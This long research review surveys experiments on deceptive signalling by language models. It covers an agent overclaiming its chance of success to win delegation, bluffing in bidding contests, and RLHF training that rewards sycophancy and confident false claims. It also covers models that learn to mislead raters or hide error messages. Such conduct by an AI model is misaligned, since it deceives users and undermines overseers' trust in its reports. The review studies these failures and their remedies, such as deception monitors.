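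The researchers tested whether the models were working out the equilibrium or just following the hint by giving them an interval count that no equilibrium can have. Gemini 3.5 Flash still named an interval from the true equilibrium in 9 to 35 percent of messages. The other models did so in at most 2 percent, so they may have been building intervals to fit the number in the prompt.

The correct hint raised the sender's loss in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias. We should expect this against a receiver who has already learned how the sender writes, since the sender then loses more from equilibrium intervals than from precise numbers. The models' precision without the hint is therefore weak evidence of honesty, because vagueness would not have helped the sender.

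### Paid when the user delegates

A claim about one's own chance of success is less open to interpretation. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) study an AI agent that reports how likely it is to complete a task. Their prompt defines an honest agent as one that always reports its true probability. If the prompt gives the agent's chance as 0.15 and the agent reports 0.85, its claim is false.

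Success on the task is worth 1 to the user. She can do it herself, which always succeeds and leaves her with 0.50 after the effort, or she can pay the agent 0.10 to attempt it. The agent succeeds with probability 0.85 on easy tasks and 0.15 on hard ones, so delegating is worth 0.75 on an easy task and 0.05 on a hard one. She should delegate if the chance of success is above 0.60. The agent earns 0.10 whenever she delegates, even if it fails.

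The game lasts two rounds. The user does not know whether the agent is honest or strategic, or how often its tasks are easy, and she sees a result only if she delegates. In the last round, a strategic agent has no future fee to protect, so it always makes a high claim if that gets it the task and a low claim does not.

Concern for reputation does not keep the agent honest in the first round if the user expects honesty. She would assume that every high claim came from an easy task. Easy tasks fail 15 percent of the time, so she would put a failure down to bad luck. A bluff would therefore earn the agent a fee without hurting its reputation. Honest reporting is not an equilibrium, even with a perfectly rational user.

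She may keep delegating even though she knows some agents bluff. Suppose half the agents are honest, half the tasks are easy, and every strategic agent always claims 0.85. Out of 100 tasks, 75 come with a high claim, of which 50 are easy and 25 are hard. On average, these 75 tasks succeed 62 percent of the time, just above the 60 percent she needs.

If the first-round task then fails, she becomes too suspicious to delegate again. A strategic agent with a hard task must weigh the fee it can get now against an 85 percent chance of losing the next one. In equilibrium, it always bluffs if the first round makes up more than 46 percent of its total payoff, and only sometimes bluffs if the first round makes up less.

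### How often the model bluffed

Arghal and colleagues gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model. They described it as strategic and highly capable, told it to maximize its payoff, and gave it its true chance of success. Over about 4,000 responses, the model claimed high confidence on 98 percent of easy tasks and 56 percent of hard ones.

The 56 percent figure depends heavily on the prompt. It comes from a version that asked the model to work out its expected payoff from each claim before choosing. In other versions that also explained the user's information, the rate was between 62 and 86 percent.

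Where the equilibrium requires the agent to bluff on every hard task, the model did so 72 percent of the time. It seems to have bluffed less because it underestimated the user's trust, so the shortfall need not reflect reluctance to lie. Its payoff estimates implied a 68 percent chance that the user would delegate after a high claim, in cases where she was certain to do so. When its estimates favoured one claim, it made that claim 95 percent of the time. The models in the cheap-talk test, by contrast, added the bias once, which is optimal only for a sender that expects complete trust.

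The researchers repeated the test with multiple-choice mathematics questions, where the model had to judge its own chance of being right. They asked each question once plainly and once as part of the game:

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 82% | 86% |
| Correct answers | 73% | 67% |
| Extra confidence when right rather than wrong | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
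| Accuracy when confidence was 90% or more | 87% | 74% |

In the game, 56 percent of the model's confidence reports were exactly 100 percent, much as students tend to choose the highest message. The model also gave fewer correct answers, for reasons Arghal and colleagues could not establish, and this drop in accuracy accounts for part of its greater overconfidence. The fall in the third row matters more to a user, because it means the model's confidence is a poorer guide to which answers to trust.

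### What scepticism cannot recover

Arghal and colleagues used the reporting rates from the main experiment to calculate how much a user loses, modelling the user as a mathematical rule rather than a person. Averaged over the beliefs they studied, a credulous user loses 68 percent of what it would gain by delegating to an honest agent. A strategic user, which accounts for how the model reports, still suffers 71 percent of that loss. Scepticism therefore recovers about 20 of the 68 percentage points, and the other 48 are due to lost information.

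A simplified one-round example shows where the two parts come from. Suppose strategic agents claim high confidence on every easy task and on 56 percent of hard ones. The table gives the user's average gain per task compared with doing every task herself.

| | Gain if every agent were honest | Credulous user's gain | Strategic user's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of agents honest, half of tasks easy | 0.125 | 0.062 | 0.062 |
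| No agents honest, 30% of tasks easy | 0.075 | −0.101 | 0 |

In the first row, tasks with a high claim succeed 70 percent of the time. The strategic user does best to delegate all of them, so she loses as much to bluffs as the credulous user does, and the whole loss comes from lost information. In the second row, such tasks succeed only 45 percent of the time, so she does the work herself. She avoids the bad delegations but also gives up the chance to delegate the easy tasks that an honest agent would have identified. The pattern in the full calculation is similar. Lost information accounts for 59 percent of the loss when the user thinks one agent in ten is honest, and 95 percent when she thinks nine in ten are.

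Strategic investors could undo the stock analyst's exaggeration because each profit led to a different report. Here, the model makes the same claim about easy tasks and the hard tasks it bluffs on, just as companies of different quality shared a rating of 10, so receivers can't tell the tasks apart by discounting the claim. Claiming high confidence on most hard tasks therefore harms even receivers who know the model's habits, whereas always adding 0.12 to the state harms only those who fail to subtract it.

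### When the reader can check

In these two experiments, the receivers were statistical rules. In *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026), five language models played both sender and receiver in simulated job applications, insurance claims and used-car listings. The sender knows 12 or 24 facts and chooses which to mention. The receiver can check some of the facts, which lowers its own payoff, and then estimates all of them. The sender's payoff rises when the receiver overestimates certain facts, but falls with each claim the sender makes and falls further if a check exposes a false one.

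To isolate the effect of checking, the researchers reran the game with one sender, Grok-4.1-Fast, and one receiver, GPT-5-mini. When the receiver couldn't check anything, the sender invented and exaggerated much more. When the receiver automatically saw the truth about every fact the sender mentioned, most fabrication stopped, but the sender left out more of the unfavourable facts. The receiver's estimates were most accurate with automatic checking and least accurate with none. Without checks, it also rejected more true claims. The version without checks also made claims free, so the lack of checking may not explain all of the increase in lying.

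Mahmud and colleagues conclude that skill as a sender and skill as a receiver are "largely inverse". Their results for the version with 12 facts suggest a narrower conclusion:

| Model | Payoff as sender | Accuracy as receiver | Cost of checks | Payoff as receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
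| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.47 | 0.83 | 1.03 | −0.20 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 |

The inverse pattern appears only if GPT-4.1-mini, which did poorly in both roles, is left out. The models were almost equally accurate as receivers. Their payoffs differed because some spent far more on checks, so the weak receivers were wasteful rather than gullible. The researchers tested only one receiver without checks, so it is unknown how accurate the others would have been without them.

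### Does competition make models more deceptive?

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), six models bid for contracts in 50 simulated business scenarios. Each bidder knew its own true abilities, costs and timelines. Another model, GPT-4o, chose the winner from the bids alone. In a separate role as auditor, GPT-4o compared the bids with the facts. After a session, each bidder reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions. The table gives the range across the six models when the prompt neither allowed nor prohibited deception.

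| | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with at least one falsehood | 84–94% | 90–98% |
| Turns containing deception | 36–64% | 48–78% |
| Contracts won | 2–10% | 20–48% |

Deception increased, but it was already present in most sessions. The bidders' win rate changed more, and better lies may not be the only reason. When the researchers steered the revision towards honesty, Gemini-2.5-Pro won every contract, though it still made more than five deceptive claims per session. But strategies revised towards deception transferred better to new scenarios. In nine unfamiliar scenarios, Qwen3-Max won all of its contests after a revision that favoured deception, and 67 percent after one that favoured honesty.

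Ying and colleagues describe deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy. The definition in the previous section requires them to show that a few honest bidders would do worse than the deceivers around them, but their experiment follows each agent through only a single revision. The client never finds out whether the winner can deliver, so it has no chance to become sceptical.

Other experiments do not show a steady rise in deception over time. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), agents exchanged messages in a market for information and were most deceptive in the first round. Showing them the past history increased deception, while telling them to act strategically had no clear effect. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents that shared a resource and announced what they intended to do also lied about their intentions. A disclosure condition changed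 the kind of lie but not the overall rate. Messages can also help models cooperate. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) found that allowing messages in repeated games played by four small models raised average payoffs and made the players switch actions less often.

### Incentives written into the prompt

All these experiments assign the model a stake. Gpt-oss-120b, for example, bluffed after the prompt described it as strategic and instructed it to maximize a fee. The experiments show that models often slant their claims when a prompt gives them a reason to, but the rates do not measure how often a model misleads people who just ask it for help.

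Some studies look for deception that nobody requested. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025), models write freely before choosing an action in a simple game. A false announcement counts as deception only if the sender could gain from it. The instructions still give the model the number of points each outcome is worth, which a user asking for advice does not.

A model that breaks a promise may not have lied. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that nine models departed from their announced actions in 56.6 percent of scenarios. The researchers, not the models, wrote the announcements, so that every model faced the same choices. For most models, the written reasoning usually did not acknowledge that the action broke a promise. Shi and colleagues think this looks more like unreflective pursuit of the payoff than deliberate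 deception.

In ordinary use, a model's stake would have to come from something other than a payoff rule in the prompt, such as the judgments that people rewarded during its training. How it words its claims might also depend on how credulous it expects its readers to be. None of these experiments varies the credulous share α, so none tests the central prediction of the mixed-audience model. Adding one sentence to Hasani Balyani and colleagues' prompts would be enough to test it. Away from the top of the scale, a strategic sender with a bias of 0.04 should add 0.04 if told that every receiver takes numbers literally, and 0.08 if told that half of them do and the rest know how the sender writes.

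## Human raters as receivers during training

Developers train chatbots partly on people's judgments of their answers, which creates an incentive that isn't stated in any prompt. If people approve of an answer because they believe its claims, training makes such claims more common, whether or not they are true.

### From ratings to habits

*The Polite Liar* (2025) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in three stages. Developers first train the model to imitate good answers. They then ask human raters to compare pairs of answers, and fit a second program, the reward model, to predict which answer a rater would prefer. Finally, the model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

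Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work through the mathematics. The reward model gives each answer a score, r. In the most common version, the difference between two scores predicts the raters' choice:

chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)).

If A scores 1 higher than B, raters prefer it 73 percent of the time. The last stage maximizes the average score minus a penalty for straying from the starting model. In the ideal case, each answer's new probability is proportional to

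(old probability) × e^(βr),

where β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees with it 20 percent of the time and corrects it otherwise. If raters prefer agreement 73 percent of the time, the agreeing answer scores 1 higher. After training with β = 1, the model agrees 40 percent of the time, and with β = 2 it agrees 65 percent of the time. A starting model that agreed only 1 percent of the time would reach 7 percent with β = 2, so a model that rarely agrees with false beliefs at the start changes little.

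### Approval as the receiver's action

The parts of this process correspond to those of a communication game:

| Communication game | Training |
|---|---|
| Sender | The model |
| Receiver | The rater, or the reward model in her place |
| State | How good the answer really is |
| Message | The answer, including what it claims or implies about its own quality |
| Receiver's action | The rating |
| Best response | A gradual shift towards answers that earn higher ratings |

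Like evolution, training selects habits by their results, so a model can learn to mislead raters without knowing that they exist or wanting to fool them. The definition of deception in the survey *AI Deception* (2025) suits this case because it does not require intent. A signal is deceptive if it leads the receiver to a false belief, and so to an action that benefits the sender. A lie in Sobel's sense is harder to establish because the sender has to believe that the message is false.

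A credulous rater scores an answer by what it claims, while a strategic rater would discount those claims according to how often the current model makes such claims when they are false. Few raters can know how often this happens, because they see isolated answers from a model that keeps changing. The developer is better placed to know, since it can compare approval with accuracy over thousands of answers. A second checker who re-examines approved answers could also act as a strategic receiver.

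The reward model makes it harder for raters to stay strategic because it does not change while the developer trains the model against it. Even the judgments of strategic raters become a fixed rule, and the sender can learn to offset their discount, as it can with the investors who always subtract 2. The developer has to collect new ratings to update the discount.

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) places the misunderstanding in the model instead. In this theory, the model learns from feedback but cannot distinguish approval from accuracy. Agreeing with a mistaken user earns approval, which the model treats as evidence that agreeing was right. The habit of agreeing can then become stable or come and go in cycles. The theory still requires a flawed receiver whose feedback sometimes rewards agreement with a mistake.

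### A sender that always wants a higher rating

Like the salesman on commission, and unlike the stock analyst, a model trained for approval always gains from a higher rating.

The following calculation is an illustration, not a result from the literature. Let x be an answer's true quality and m the quality it claims. Credulous raters, a share α, give it a rating of m, and strategic raters give it s(m), the quality they infer. Something also penalizes the gap between claim and truth, with strength k. The model's payoff is

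αm + (1 − α)s(m) − k(m − x)².

At the best claim, a slightly higher or lower one makes no difference:

α + (1 − α)s′(m) = 2k(m − x).

With a constant overstatement, s′(m) is again 1. The left side is then α + (1 − α) = 1 for every α, so the overstatement is 1/(2k), or 4 when k = 1/8. The table compares this with the analyst's overstatement of b/α when b = 1.

| Credulous share α | Analyst's overstatement | Approval-seeking model's overstatement | Average rating error for the model |
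|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 4 | 0.4 |

The share of raters who are credulous now determines only how many raters the model deceives. Unlike in the analyst's market, teaching some raters to be sceptical therefore does not expose the others to larger lies.

Scepticism doesn't make the claims more honest either. A rater who subtracts 4 still gives one more point for each extra point claimed. But if half the raters check the true quality and rate that, an extra point of exaggeration raises the average rating by only half a point, and the overstatement falls from 4 to 2.

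Without any penalty (k = 0), the model always gains by claiming higher quality, so on a scale from 0 to 10 it claims a 10 for every answer. If true quality is spread evenly across the scale, strategic raters give every answer a 5, while credulous raters give every answer a 10.

The usual penalty for diverging from the starting model can take the place of k. Suppose the starting model's claims form a bell curve around the truth with a variance of 4. With β = 1 and ratings that rise one for one with claims, the training formula shifts the whole curve up by 4, the same overstatement as k = 1/8 gives. But this penalty measures distance from the starting model rather than from the truth, so if the starting model already overstated by 1, the trained one would overstate by 5.

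### When raters prefer agreement

Raters can also reward an error without changing their beliefs. Developers call a model sycophantic when it agrees with users at the expense of the truth. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts a finding by Sharma and colleagues that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. A rater might share the user's mistake, or might find the agreeing answer kinder.

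Telling raters what they already believe or like to hear fits the game less well than inflating claims does. A rater who already shares the mistake isn't credulous, because the message did not create her false belief. A rater who knows the answer is wrong but likes its tone has no false belief. The model gains approval in both cases, but a measure of how readily raters believe messages would miss them.

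Shapira and colleagues tested how often this preference carries over to public reward models. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken suggestion, and generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average.

The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the selected answer more sycophantic on prompts where agreement scored higher, and more truthful on the others. The same training pressure can therefore help or harm, depending on which answers the reward model scores higher.

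Even when raters mildly prefer agreement overall, a few excellent corrections can give corrections the higher average score. Suppose that, out of ten corrections, an agreeing answer beats each of nine 60 percent of the time, but the tenth beats agreement 99 percent of the time. Agreement wins 54 percent of all comparisons, but its average score is slightly lower because the tenth correction scores about 4.6 higher than agreement, while the others score only 0.4 lower.

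Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, since that person is more likely to share the mistake. They also derive a remedy that subtracts a fixed amount from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the earlier example, subtracting 1 would keep agreement at its original 20 percent. To use this remedy, the developer has to detect agreement reliably during training, which is hard when an answer only implies it.

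### Confidence and claims at the ceiling

*The Polite Liar* argues that raters also penalize admissions of uncertainty, and often prefer a confident, slightly wrong answer to a cautious, correct one. It bases this on research from 2020 to 2022 and adds no new measurements.

A newer experiment shows what can happen to uncertainty when training rewards immediate satisfaction. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied shopping assistants built on two small Llama models. A customer wanted a product with a certain feature, and the assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had it, showed that it lacked it, or left the matter open. There were 1,200 scenarios of each kind. These are the results for the larger model:

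| What the assistant's information showed | Said the product had the feature, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| It had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

When the information did not settle the question, the assistant said so 62 percent of the time before training and 10 percent of the time afterwards. Its claims moved towards the maximum, as the calculation predicts when the penalty for falsehood is weak.

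Liang and colleagues estimated the assistant's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They found that it had become less committed to reporting the truth rather than more confused about it. If those probabilities count as beliefs, many of its false claims were lies in Sobel's sense.

Even a strategic customer would be worse off after training. Across the three kinds of scenario, the assistant's information supported 73 percent of its positive claims before training but only 39 percent afterwards. A customer who ignored the assistant would expect the feature in a third of cases, so a positive claim after training was almost no evidence that the feature was present.

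### Did training teach models to mislead people?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment with human raters. In it, 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each computer program. Neither group knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. The table shows how often the raters approved wrong answers.

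| Task | What training rewarded | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Predicted judgments of people who had evaluated similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Predicted preferences of visitors to a public chatbot comparison site | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models became more convincing without becoming noticeably more accurate. On the reading task, they supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and more consistent arguments. Readers had good reason to be careful, since they earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one. Programmers spent slightly longer checking the trained model's programs but still misjudged them more often.

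In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems with the original paper's training. On the reading task, the reward model never saw the passage, so it could judge only how plausible an argument sounded. The sender, the model writing the answers, saw a heavily shortened passage that in 86 to 88 percent of cases did not contain enough information to settle the question, so it usually did not know the state.

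Another team repeated the training with the reward based on general preferences, using a newer model and giving the full passage to both the reward model and the model writing the answers. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas the original experiment had found no improvement. When they kept the newer model but again hid the passage from the reward model and shortened it for the model writing the answers, accuracy stayed near chance, although rewards no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. The original team replied that real raters often lack the time to check long texts, so limited information was part of the design.

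Chandna and colleagues replicated only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. Shortened inputs affected the programming task too, though less severely. The people in the original study did approve more wrong answers, but that is weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. In terms of the earlier calculation, the original reading task had almost no penalty for falsehood. Once the reward model could compare answers with the passage, it rewarded accuracy.

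Wen and colleagues had similarly found that when they rewarded the model for being correct, it became more accurate and its remaining errors misled people far less often.

### Raters who see only part of the work

Raters have even more trouble getting the facts when a model carries out a task, because they may see only its final report. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) had already modelled this case in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. Their rater sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and rates the result she expects.

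One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. The values here are invented for illustration. A successful installation is worth 6, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6, and not trying to install it 0. An attempt succeeds half the time. When the rater sees no message, she believes the assistant hid a failure with probability p and did nothing with probability 1 − p.

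| What the assistant does | True average value | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Tries, and shows any error | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tries, and hides any error | 0 | 3 − 3p |

If p is 0.5, hiding errors gets an average rating of 1.5, so training favours it. Showing errors gets a higher average rating only if the rater thinks the chance of a hidden failure is above 83 percent. Lang and colleagues use the term "deceptive inflation" for the result of too little suspicion.

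Too much suspicion also causes problems. In another example, a successful installation normally produces no message. If the rater takes silence to mean that the assistant did nothing, the assistant learns to print a long log that she would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. They prove that if the rater's observations depend only on what happened, and training for ratings produces a worse policy than training for true value would, at least one of these two faults must appear.

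A rater who knew exactly how the assistant behaved and reasoned perfectly would remove the gap between average ratings and average value. She would know about any change in its behavior, so it would gain nothing by hiding errors. Lang and colleagues consider such a rater unrealistic. The strategic receivers in the analyst's market know less than she would. They know what the analyst does in equilibrium but cannot see him deviate from it, so he still has to inflate.

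They also tried correcting for what the rater could not see. In four small simulations, ordinary training never found the best policy, while training that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three. In the fourth, the ratings did not contain enough information to work out what she wanted. The method requires the developer to know what a rater believes about what she cannot see, which is difficult outside a simulation.

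### Rating after the outcome

Another remedy is to let people rate an answer after they learn what resulted from it. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the researchers trained one shopping assistant on immediate ratings and another on ratings given after a simulated outcome. Then 200 people shopped with one or the other. Participants rated the assistant once after deciding whether to buy and again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirements.

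| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regretted decisions | 64% | 23% |

Customers were about equally satisfied with both assistants before they knew the outcome. A developer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the assistant that served customers better.

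Even if a simulation predicts outcomes wrongly, the assistant cannot improve its rating by raising the customer's hopes, as long as the errors don't depend on what it told her. The method suits products whose features someone can check. The outcomes of medical or career advice are harder to simulate, because they may take years to appear and depend on many other things.

### Are AI judges credulous too?

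Developers increasingly use AI models as raters. In the *RLHS* experiments, a larger Llama model stood in for customers. When it rated conversations immediately, its satisfaction ratings rose during training while the true value of its purchases fell. When it received simulated outcomes before rating, both rose. An AI judge, like a person, can therefore reward false claims it can't check, and the same judge does better with more information.

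These results do not show how credulous the judge was in the sense of α, because it had no information about the product's hidden features except what the assistant said. To measure α, researchers would have to tell the judge that the assistant gained from a sale and see whether the judge still took its claims literally. The reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested are also AI judges. They favored agreement on about a third of prompts, which shows that replacing people with a program trained on their choices does not remove the people's biases.

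AI judges have one practical advantage. They can read the whole record of a long task, which few human raters have time to do.

### Training that penalizes deception

Developers can also penalize deception directly. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) simulated conversations such as a seller describing a house to a buyer. After each message, an AI judge given the facts estimated how far the buyer's beliefs were from the truth. Eight models deceived in about 26 percent of their turns without being told to. Models trained with RLHF averaged 43 percent, but other differences between the models may have contributed to the higher rate.

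Abdulhai and colleagues then trained a model with a penalty for creating false beliefs, and it deceived 77.6 percent less than other models trained to follow instructions. The penalty corresponds to the deception cost in Bertomeu and Cheynel's theory, which could lead to large overstatements because their receivers were strategic. Abdulhai and colleagues instead modelled a listener who takes stated facts to be almost certainly true. An overstatement gives such a listener a false belief, so penalizing deception also discourages inflated claims.

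Training can penalize a lie only if the lie is detected. Cundy and Gleave (2025) found in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* that whether training makes a model honest depends partly on how many lies the detector catches.

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a strategic receiver to training. The ordinary evaluator sees only the result of a task. A second model, the monitor, reads the full record and looks for deception, and a verifier checks its findings. A valid finding earns the monitor a reward and the agent a penalty of the same kind. The monitor also receives a penalty for overlooking deception or making a false accusation, which discourages it from accusing everyone.

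With a reliable verifier, honesty is the agent's best choice if the expected penalty for deceiving exceeds the gain. If deception raises its rating by 2 and the monitor proves 40 percent of deceptions, the penalty must be more than 5. Honesty remains the best choice when the verifier makes small mistakes, as long as an accurate finding still scores higher than an inaccurate one and the penalty is still large enough.

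In tests on small models, the approach reduced deception in role-playing tasks by 26 percent more than the best alternative, and it also worked when the monitor was less capable than the agent. Because the monitor learns alongside the agent, it can learn to recognize new ways of misleading the evaluator, which addresses the weakness of a fixed discount.

### Receivers who can change the sender

The credulous investors in Kartik and colleagues' model follow a fixed rule and have no power over the analyst. Developers, however, can train their raters, pay them to check, give them tools, or change the model being trained. The share of raters who are credulous during training is therefore partly the developer's choice.

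Some of these measures help less than we might expect. Wen and colleagues paid raters for accuracy, chose experienced people, and let the programmers run their own tests, but wrong programs from the trained model often passed those tests. Depending on the setting, between 71 and 90 percent of raters made more mistakes after the model was trained, so the errors did not come from a small credulous group, as a fixed α would imply. The same people judged some answers well and others badly, depending on what they could check in the time they had.

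Retraining is the developer's strongest advantage over an investor. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. Chandna and colleagues attribute such failures in released products to training on users' reactions rather than on paid raters' judgments. The flattery was also easy to notice once the model was in use.

A persuasive wrong answer is harder for a developer to notice, because it can fool the developer too. In Wen and colleagues' three settings, training raised the raters' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points while accuracy barely changed. A developer who looked only at approval would have thought the model had improved and seen no reason to retrain it.

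## Users as receivers after release

Developers can choose the raters who judge a model during training, but they have little control over who uses it afterwards. Users often ask about things they don't know, and many never find out whether the answer was right.

### Following an adviser that keeps being wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn to distrust a chatbot that misleads them. In their first three experiments, students answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. For the first four, the chatbot always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. On the fifth, it always disagreed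 with the student. The table shows how often students then switched to its answer.

| Fifth question | Students saw the correct answers as they went along? | Switched after four right answers | Switched after four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the student was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the student was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| One the student had right and felt sure of | Yes | 67% | 21% |
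| One the student had right and felt sure of | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the chatbot's record made no significant difference. Students who were unsure about the fifth question also rated how often the chatbot had been wrong, on a scale from 1 to 7. Those without feedback rated the misleading chatbot 4.0 and the accurate one 3.0, while those with feedback rated them 5.6 and 3.0.

Feedback could also make students easier to mislead. After they had seen the chatbot get four answers right, 67 percent let it talk them out of a correct answer they had felt about 95 percent sure of, compared with 38 percent without feedback. Feedback helps users recognize an adviser that is always wrong, but it also lets an adviser build trust on small matters and exploit it on a large one, as Ettinger and Jehiel's house seller does.

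These results do not measure the credulous share α, because an unsure student may be right to follow a chatbot if nobody has told her it was instructed to mislead, and because the chatbot's arguments also influenced students. In the third experiment, some students saw only a one-line hint that named an answer. Without feedback, 16 to 19 percent of them abandoned the correct answer they felt surest of. This is within the range of 0.1 to 0.3 from the sender-receiver experiments, although players in those experiments knew the sender's motive and had no strong opinion of their own.

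Students who noticed the errors could not tell whether they came from honest mistakes or instructions to mislead, rating the two explanations about equally likely, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7. A strategic user can ignore an adviser that is guessing, but she can correct for a biased one only if she knows the direction of the bias.

### How sure an answer sounds

People also misjudge how accurate individual answers are. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the probabilities the model assigned to them. The model's probabilities predicted which answers were right much better than people's confidence did. On multiple-choice questions, people who read the model's usual explanations mostly overestimated its accuracy.

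Confident wording is a poor guide to accuracy too. According to *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), models writing in English are less accurate when they express certainty. A system that benefits when users follow its advice has little reason to hedge. Arghal and colleagues' agent, for example, earned a fee whenever the user delegated.

*Is That Clear?* (2026) reviews experiments on how the presentation of an answer affects how much people rely on it. People relied less on a model that expressed doubt in the first person. Explanations made them more likely to accept recommendations, whether right or wrong, while links to sources helped them reject wrong ones.

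Giving users more detail about an AI's uncertainty does not always help them. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking how uncertain the AI was about individual words made people agree with it more often, but did not help them find errors. Marking how uncertain it was about the relationships it described made people click fewer links and search the web less. They seem to have relied on the AI's own account of its uncertainty instead of checking.

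### Users who reject good advice

Other users trust AI too little. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes research in which people hesitated to accept a model's predictions even though the model was much more accurate than humans. Explanations did not solve the problem. Among students in Jones and colleagues' experiment who saw one-line hints without feedback, 75 percent kept their own wrong answer when the hint was right.

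People may also think less of those who use AI. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted individuals and organizations less after learning that they had used AI. These experiments measured trust in the users of AI, so they don't show whether readers believe what an AI tells them.

General wariness does not always make people sceptical of a particular answer. Students interviewed for *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) suspected that companies might pay for links in a chatbot's answers, but tended to trust its citations. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), between 38 and 44 percent of participants changed a decision from approval to rejection after talking to an AI. Participants who knew more about AI relied on its advice more.

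### Telling users what the system wants

Since August 2026, EU law has required companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI system. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether such disclosure makes people harder to persuade. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. It moved opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale when people saw no label and by 13.1 points when they saw a prominent AI label. When people also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim, it moved their opinions by 6.3 points.

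At least 98 percent of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI, so the label added little information, and it did not disclose the AI's bias. The averages would be the same whether the fuller disclosure made everyone discount the arguments by half or made half the people ignore them.

The disclosure might work less well against a system that could respond to it. In this experiment, the chatbot had no information about what its reader had seen, so it could not compensate for the warning by arguing harder, as the analyst compensates for investors who always subtract 2. The chatbot was also instructed to use facts and evidence, so people who resisted it may have missed some good arguments.

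A warning had much less effect on shoppers. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to receive. They had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. The last column of the table counts people who noticed no promotion as zero.

| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
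|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them secretly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

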